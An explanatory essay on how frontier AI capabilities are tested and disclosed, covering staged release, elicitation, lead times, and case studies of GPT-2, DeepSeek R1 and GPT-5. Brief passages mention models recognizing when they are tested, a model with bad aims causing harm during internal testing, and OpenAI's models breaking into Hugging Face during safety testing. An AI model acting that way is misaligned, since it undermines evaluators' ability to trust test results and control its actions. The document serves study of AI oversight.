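# Seeing frontier AI capabilities early: staged release, launch claims and testing before release

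## How dangerous capabilities are found, and who learns of them when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models on huge collections of text and code and then offer customers access. Some of the models' abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a beginner work with dangerous viruses, could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. Researchers call these dangerous capabilities.

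The company that trains a model is usually the first to learn of its dangerous capabilities. Governments tend to learn later, and the public later still. How much the delay matters depends on what those who learn later could have done with the time. A software maker might have fixed its products, or a health ministry might have warned its hospitals. A developer can give them more time through staged release, which means giving access to a model in steps (by size, group of users or function) instead of all at once.

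### Why a model's abilities can come as a surprise

A frontier model develops its abilities during training, rather than having them written in by its developer. The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the amount of computing power. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it gets better at predicting text. Later rounds refine it for particular kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, says that developers cannot always predict what behaviors will emerge from this process.

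A model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model and its training data grow, and developers use that curve to plan. Particular skills are much harder to forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes predicting performance on a given task from average error as an unsolved problem, partly because some skills look absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones.

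Chance also seems to affect when a model acquires a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed language models of five sizes through training, with ten runs per size, each starting from different random values. Some skills appeared abruptly, at a point that varied by chance from run to run. The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and earlier work had found that larger models acquire a given skill more reliably, so chance may matter less at the frontier. This is hard to check because a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, too much to repeat ten times for a test.

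So developers have to test for abilities after the fact.

### The main kinds of test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates the range of testing methods. The cheapest method is a set of questions. AISI keeps two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and a job to finish. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model must break into a small program and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

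Some tests use larger simulated environments, such as cyber ranges, which imitate a whole computer network. One of AISI's ranges takes 32 steps to complete. Trials with human users, often called uplift studies, compare a group that works with the model to one that works without it. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. In red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do harm, for instance by devising ways around its safeguards.

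Developers generally start with the tests that need the fewest resources, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 description of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Automated comparisons with older models take days. Checks on a specific skill that experts think a would-be attacker lacks take between a few days and a couple of weeks. Full simulations of an attack, with human participants, use so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

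Cheap tests become less useful as models improve. A benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford warning that tests meant to last for years are now saturated within months. Replacements can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of one testing company says a harder hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

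Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The model saturated many of the company's most objective tests, so the remaining evidence was trends across models, which Anthropic considers noisy, and its staff's impressions, which it considers subjective.

### Why the same model can get very different scores

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They might write better instructions or use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. They might also add a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and split a job into parts. AISI reports that in late 2024, good scaffolds raised the average success rate on a well-known programming benchmark by almost 40%.

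Testers rarely know that they have found the best setup, and outsiders keep looking for better ones after a release. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behavior testers find as a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A feat that testers have observed is a sound lower bound, but a percentage score is a less reliable one, because the model may have trained on questions much like those in the test, which would make its score too high.

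Test results can also depend on the computing budget. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers limit how many a model can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a test of advanced mathematics. A larger budget added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, but only 0.3 points on a medical test and a software engineering test. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. The mathematics test also had only 12 problems, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

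The hacking results are more worrying. All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they hit the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this generous test did not show the most they could do. Newer models also got further with large token budgets than older ones did. Testers who keep the old limit will therefore tend to underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

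Then there is the number of attempts. Let p be the chance that a model succeeds in one attempt and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding on each of k = 10 independent attempts, all ten fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. The 30% rate matters to a customer who wants dependable software, while the 97% rate matters to an attacker who needs to get in only once.

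Rare successes are easy to miss. AISI normally repeated each task ten times per model. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries, all ten repetitions will fail about 90% of the time, while someone who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula then gives an upper bound. A model that succeeds 60% of the time against half of all systems and never against the rest has an average success rate of 30%. But at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen system will succeed only about half the time, because repeated attempts don't help against the systems it can never beat.

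Bay and Yearick also point out that a correct answer is of little use to someone who cannot tell it from the wrong ones. McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this. Repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. The difficulty of recognizing a correct answer probably offers little protection against hacking, since an intruder can usually see whether the attack worked.

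All of this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and models increasingly recognize when they are under test.

### From training to general availability

Testing starts before training ends. Developers save checkpoints (versions of the model from particular points in training) and run quick tests on them. If the results jump unexpectedly, the company knows to tighten security or schedule slower tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some risks exist well before release, such as a sophisticated adversary stealing the model, but acknowledges that it is difficult to predict the finished model from an early checkpoint.

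Internal deployment, the developer's own use of a model unavailable to outsiders, often comes next. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to wide internal use on February 24, 2026.

The developer also invites outsiders to test the model. For Mythos Preview, these included government organizations, which tested for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Testing conditions vary, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, which rules out the large token budgets and many repetitions that a thorough test needs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organization METR, blamed the fact that the arrangement is voluntary, which means testers "have to stay on [developers'] good side."

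Officials learn through this testing or through a briefing from the company, and they may not make what they learn public. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. So for about two years, British officials had test results that most users of the same models never saw.

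The public learns of a model's capabilities when the developer announces it, usually with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer may at first give access only to trusted partners, organizations that get the model early, usually to strengthen their defenses. General availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model, comes last.

Companies do not always follow this order. Some begin limited deployments while tests are still running, and many models skip the limited-access stage. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, which supports his argument. For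 misuse by outsiders, however, the date of general availability still matters most, because most of them cannot use the model before then.

### Five dates and the time between them

To work out who had time to prepare, one needs to know when the developer knew of the capability, when a government knew, when the public knew, when the model became generally available, and when another developer matched it. Lead time is the number of days between an audience learning of a capability and that capability becoming generally available. Here is an invented case, counted from the day of the developer's discovery:

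| Event | Day | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's tests reveal the capability | 0 | 100 days |
| The developer briefs a government | 30 | 70 days |
| The developer announces the model | 60 | 40 days |
| The model becomes generally available | 100 | |
| Another developer matches it | 160 | |

If the second developer is faster and puts an equally capable model on general sale on day 80, every lead time shrinks by 20 days, even though the first developer has kept to its plan. The public then has 20 days instead of 40. It would be worse if the rival's model were open-weight, because anyone could download its parameters and nobody could then withdraw access. AISI estimated in its 2025 trends report that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months.

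Lead time can also be negative. If users discover a capability three months after general availability by using a better scaffold, anyone who needed to prepare for it will be starting late.

In practice, it is hard to say exactly when a developer or government learned of a capability. A developer may suspect it for weeks before a test confirms it, and one government office may know while another does not. One model may also match another only in part. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. This shows that GPT-5.5 matched the first model on that simulation, but not how the two compare on other tasks.

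In a small experiment described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. The agent needed human help once. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before they told the public, and they advised app stores to prepare for automated spam.

### Launch framing

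Most people first hear of a capability from the company selling the model. Launch framing, which is the name, claims, comparisons and warnings a developer uses to announce a model, can make the model look stronger than it is. Kapoor and colleagues explain that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, so a model can get the top score and still disappoint in ordinary work. Warnings can also make a model look stronger, since a product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, though it allowed that Anthropic's caution might be justified.

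Framing can also make a model look weaker. A small increase in the version number suggests a small gain in ability, whatever the tests found. If a company truthfully reports that its model failed to complete an attack in ten attempts on a tight budget, a reader may conclude that the model cannot do it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method describes only one test configuration. An official reading a launch announcement would want to know how many attempts the testers made, how many tokens and which tools they allowed, and whether the model could refuse.

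## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release of a language model

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page or more in prose that often looked human. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that the model also made odd mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water, and estimates that only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit.

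AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models freely. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version of GPT-2, along with a technical paper, and withheld the full model's parameters, training code and data.

### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over information such as passwords. People could already do all of this by hand, but the new danger was that it would become cheap to do in bulk. A model that fails half the time is good enough for that, because whoever runs it can read the results and throw away the bad ones.

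OpenAI's announcement was more tentative than the headlines about it. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the decision to reduce the number of groups that did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also suggested that governments consider measuring the progress of AI capabilities more systematically. The UK's AISI began testing frontier models more than four years later.

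### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In a May update, it announced a plan to publish larger versions of the model step by step, which it called "staged release".

| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download |
|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
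| November 5 | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

(The early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million. These are the same models.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also considered competitors' abilities, and in May it judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so there was little point in holding it back.

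In its May update, OpenAI also said it would share the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. By August, four research organizations were studying the full model under a noncommercial agreement that required them to submit their work to OpenAI for a safety review before publication. Terms like these give a developer some power over the people examining its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, raised a related worry, that auditors might seem at risk of losing early access if they shared unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

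### What researchers learned between the steps

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects the work of both the model and a human editor.

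A later Cornell survey scored three sizes of the model for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November post, OpenAI cited the small final gain of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. The gain from the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. Comparing a model only with the one before it makes sense for a single decision, but a developer that always does this can approve a long series of small increases without ever asking whether the total is acceptable.

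GPT-2's text was difficult to detect. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's output to 74% on the largest's. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built from another language model, reached about 95%. OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need at least 99.9%. If a website checked a million posts written by humans, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would flag 50,000, while an error rate of 0.1% would reduce that to 1,000. Fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on chosen text) made its output even harder to detect. But detectors became more accurate when they trained on text from the larger models, which was an argument for releasing those models.

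Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could produce propaganda for them. OpenAI found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of actual misuse. This is weak reassurance because anyone could run the downloaded versions on a private computer, where OpenAI could not see the output, and the company conceded that it could not know of every threat.

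### The objections

Many researchers thought the warning was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, and many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the day of the announcement. The Next Web reproduced a complaint from the researcher Matt Gardner that journalists had seen the large model but, as far as Gardner knew, no researchers had. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait.

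Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher whose essay Zeus News reproduced, suspected that both sides were partly right. The fake articles might really have alarmed OpenAI's staff, but the laboratory also had a history of drawing public attention to immature work. His main objection was that GPT-2 was mainstream research, an advance that any of dozens of laboratories might make within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve nothing.

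OpenAI replied that it had never meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. It said it was not certain that the model was safe, and that it was concerned about text generators in general. Jack Clark, its policy director, said that part of the aim was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. These replies don't answer Gardner, because researchers who wanted to check the warning in February had only the small model and samples chosen by OpenAI.

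OpenAI had defenders as well. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter that asked for the model, questioned the belief that access to AI is good in itself. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, compared an unannounced release to publishing a software flaw before anyone has had a chance to prepare. The comparison is imperfect, since a software company can use the warning to fix the flaw, and no similar fix exists for readers who believe convincing text. Howard ended up undecided, and also saw a drawback to withholding the model. A foreign government could afford to build its own for a disinformation campaign, while most of the people trying to counter the campaign could not.

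### Rebuilding the model

Howard guessed that copying GPT-2 would cost $50,000 to $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first public attempt in June, using computing power donated by Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to release the copy on July 1 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

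Leahy then decided against releasing the copy, and tests with OpenAI's help showed that it was much weaker than the original. *Addendum*, Leahy's follow-up, compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The copy scored 43.79 to GPT-2's 18.67 on one standard collection, and 109.47 to 8.63 on another. The copy was the same size as GPT-2, and Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. A rival's announcement of an equally large model is therefore poor evidence that it has matched the original.

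In late August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University succeeded in copying GPT-2 and put their model's parameters online. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Two master's students with no experience in language modeling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The team argued that releasing the model would help defenders, because so many people could copy GPT-2 and large models were the best tools for detecting generated text.

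Howard was about right on the cost. The public copy still took six months, apparently more because of restraint than difficulty. By August 20, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-size copy. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model revealed in May. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's example influenced other developers. It also shows that such restraint is fragile, because it ended as soon as one group disagreed. That group, the Brown team, had built its copy from Grover's code.

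OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying that it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the last step on November 5. By then, anyone had been able to download a model of about the same quality for more than two months.

### Was it too cautious?

In March 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led the company's policy research, objected. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage said no part of the decision had rested on that belief. Brundage also feared that the new account would place the burden of proof on anyone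 who urged caution.

The 2019 posts support Brundage's account of the reasoning, since they discuss misuse, copying and detection and never mention a sudden leap. They don't settle whether the caution was excessive, and in hindsight GPT-2 does look fairly harmless. Clark seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes his remark that someone can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison also noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.

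### Staging a model that people cannot download

A developer cannot take back a model like GPT-2 once people have downloaded it, so staging its release means holding back the stronger versions. Most later frontier models run on the developer's computers, and customers reach them over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards and cut off access if something goes wrong.

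"Staged release" has come to mean several things. A developer may offer a weaker version first, admit only a few users whom it trusts or can monitor closely, or initially switch off functions such as fine-tuning or a powerful scaffold. Withholding a scaffold is the hardest of these to enforce, because customers can usually build their own. Limiting the number of requests and offering only a chat window both help.

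Staged release depends on keeping the parameters secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before a planned release of the parameters. The parameters leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

By 2024 people who followed AI safety often recommended staged release, but some doubted how much it achieved. They argued that new models rarely went far beyond those already on the market, so there was little need to divide the release into smaller steps. If a developer tested its models well, left a margin for error and monitored their use, they thought staging would add almost nothing. They made an exception for models near a dangerous threshold, where even a modest improvement might make a catastrophe possible, and they acknowledged that no developer yet did all three of those things well.

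The last step of GPT-2's release fits the sceptical view, since readers found the full model's text barely more credible than the previous version's. But a small average gain can hide a large change in one skill, and an attacker may need only that skill. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes are minor, and that some future systems may differ greatly from their predecessors.

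The exception also covers more cases than it first seems to. Developers can use it only if they know before release that a model is near a threshold, and their tests may well have missed the model's best performance. If they stage only the models that look dangerous in testing, any they have underestimated will go to everyone at once. A short restricted period therefore seems worthwhile for any model that clearly improves on what is available. A longer one seems worthwhile when tests find something alarming, as they did before Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to defenders in 2026.

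### The five dates

| Event | Date in 2019 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI learns what GPT-2 can do | Before February 14 (its posts give no date) | More than 264 days |
| Governments learn | February 14, with the public | 264 days |
| The public learns | February 14 | 264 days |
| Other developers match it | Privately by August 20, publicly in late August | |
| The full model becomes generally available | November 5 | |

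OpenAI's posts don't mention briefing officials before the announcement. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June. Brown's copy of GPT-2 cut the public's effective lead time from almost nine months to a little over six.

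## DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 in 2025: how two launches shaped views of AI progress

By 2025, the public could usually try a new model on the day its developer announced it, so people no longer had to take the developer's word for what it could do, as they had with GPT-2. But they could still misjudge it. Two launches that year moved opinion in opposite directions. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and many people decided that China had caught up with the United States for very little money. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and many decided that AI progress was slowing. Both impressions were mostly wrong, and much of the evidence against them was already public.

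### The $5.6 million figure

R1 is an open-weight reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, rates R1's reasoning on par with that of o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024.

The claim that spread was that DeepSeek had built R1 for about $5.6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which appeared in December and describes V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips spent on training by an assumed rent:

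2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The report states that this figure covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the figure counts only chip rental, it also excludes salaries. It doesn't include the extra training that turned V3 into R1, or the cost of an earlier R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

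The number is credible for one training run, though some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the size of V3 and its training data that the run should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3's training was also efficient. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, and performed about as well as V3 or worse. But it was a mistake to treat the price of the final run as the price of developing a frontier model.

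R1 triggered a trillion-dollar selloff of technology stocks in January 2025, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Investors presumably feared that companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed far fewer, though DeepSeek's cost figure had been available for weeks. They could also have known that o1, the model R1 matched, was no longer the best, because OpenAI had announced a stronger successor in December.

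DeepSeek's chief executive had already contradicted the idea that chips no longer mattered. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China. DeepSeek later tried to train R1's successor on Chinese-made Huawei chips, reportedly with the authorities' encouragement, but had to go back to Nvidia's.

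This makes R1 mixed evidence about US export controls. The controls did not stop a Chinese company from getting near the frontier, but the company named them as its main obstacle. In August 2025, months after R1's launch, Senator Ted Budd and six colleagues wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the risks of DeepSeek's models. They asked whether the company had used restricted chips, and how Lutnick planned to use the department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to identify the dangers.

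### What people expected of GPT-5

GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4, and its name raised expectations. Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI, explained in a comment quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power in initial training as the model before. GPT-5 had not, but most people had no way of knowing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations further by calling the new model frightening and comparing it to having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject.

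OpenAI had also made two conflicting promises. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* points out that the company had raised money on the prospect of superintelligence, while its main product was a chatbot that had to be cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5 mostly served the needs of the chatbot. Altman said the company had pushed for usefulness, wide access and low cost.

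The GPT-5 launch went badly. OpenAI mislabeled charts in its presentation, and its live demonstrations had bugs. It withdrew its older models without warning, which angered users so much that the company soon brought GPT-4o back. Users also disliked the new personality and the tight usage limits. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things", according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*.

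The most damaging fault was probably in the router. GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the question's difficulty and what the user seemed to want. The router did not work properly at first. Users whose hard questions went to the fast model got worse answers than GPT-5 could give and had no clear way to tell which model had answered.

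Even a smooth launch would have disappointed some people, because competing models were so close in performance. GPT-5 did about as well as OpenAI's own o3 on several coding tests, barely beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on another, and scored clearly below xAI's Grok 4 on a set of visual puzzles. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

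### How far GPT-5 was from GPT-4

These comparisons measured GPT-5 against models a few months old at most. People remembered GPT-4, on the other hand, as a leap over much older technology. Obsolete's figures allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
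| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| METR's time horizon | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The first two tests had so little room left for improvement that progress on them was almost bound to appear slower. After GPT-4, only 14 points were left to gain on MMLU, a third of what GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3. On the software test, which still had plenty of room for improvement, the difference was very large.

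The time horizon is the best attempt at a scale that does not run out. METR gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. It does not tell us how long a model can work alone, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it does not carry over to every kind of work. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

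The horizon grew about 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling every 6.7 months, and about 27-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, doubling every 6.1 months. The difference in pace is too small to mean much, since the 95% range for GPT-5 ran from about 1 to 4.5 hours, but it is not a slowdown. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate benchmark of machine learning tasks, reports much longer horizons (24 minutes for GPT-4 and 14.5 hours for GPT-5) but a similar 36-fold increase.

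The sceptics have a decent reply in Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyzed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for a model than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Much of the increase from 5 minutes to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes therefore came where longer tasks are barely harder. Counting only gains outside the 2-to-30-minute range, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 about 13-fold, and GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 less than 5-fold.

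GPT-5 was the smaller advance on this measure. But the same analysis makes later gains more impressive, because every doubling since GPT-5 has been on the steep part of the scale.

People who had hoped for a sudden acceleration also had reason to be disappointed, because progress had sped up without any very large jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by then. Instead, they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

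### Sacks's "best case scenario"

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, posted an essay on X asking whether this was "a best case scenario for AI". The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced it on Marginal Revolution in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks mainly argued against the theory of rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes superintelligent. He said that if this were happening, companies could not keep overtaking one another, yet the best models were clustering around similar scores and developing different specialties. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, so he thought no single company or government was likely to control the technology. He added that open models offered most of the ability at a fraction of the cost. Predictions of mass job loss looked overblown to him because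 people still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the results. He acknowledged that all this could change.

Cowen agreed. He liked GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, whether utopian or destructive, and he found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing".

The clustering among companies is good evidence that none had a large public lead. It is little evidence about the speed of progress, because all the companies could be accelerating together. It also cannot rule out a lead that a company has kept secret. Sacks did not mention that close competition shortens the time others have to prepare when one company holds back a dangerous model.

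Transformer warned that the launch could give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". Obsolete argued that the story of a slowdown was already having consequences in Washington.

### Did the launch change policy?

There is little evidence for that. Sacks's post is public, and the AI safety advocate Dave Kasten said that talk of GPT-5 as a failure had spread widely in Washington. The *Financial Times* quoted a think tank researcher who thought the administration's push to export American AI was "likely" due to a changed belief about take-off, but this was a guess about motives. The newspaper also quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, on the shift toward practical uses of AI, but at first left out his next sentence, which stressed that the technology was still advancing very rapidly.

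Obsolete's most significant example is Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, which it dates to shortly after Sacks's post. But Transformer reported the day after GPT-5's launch that a backlog of license applications was delaying H20 shipments, which suggests the change was already under way. The administration had also spent months trying to win market share for American chips. GPT-5 gave its officials a convenient argument, but no documented decision would have been different without it.

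### The record since August 2025

The slowdown did not happen on tasks with checkable answers. METR's next evaluation of an OpenAI model gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too conservative, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

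By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results from a harder set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon, although the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

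Models do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best newer models were "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

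So Sacks was right that people would still have to check the output, at least through 2026. The dismissal of self-improvement has held up less well. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study from November 2026 which found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Such a speed-up would be far short of a runaway take-off, but it is the kind of effect the theory predicts would come first.

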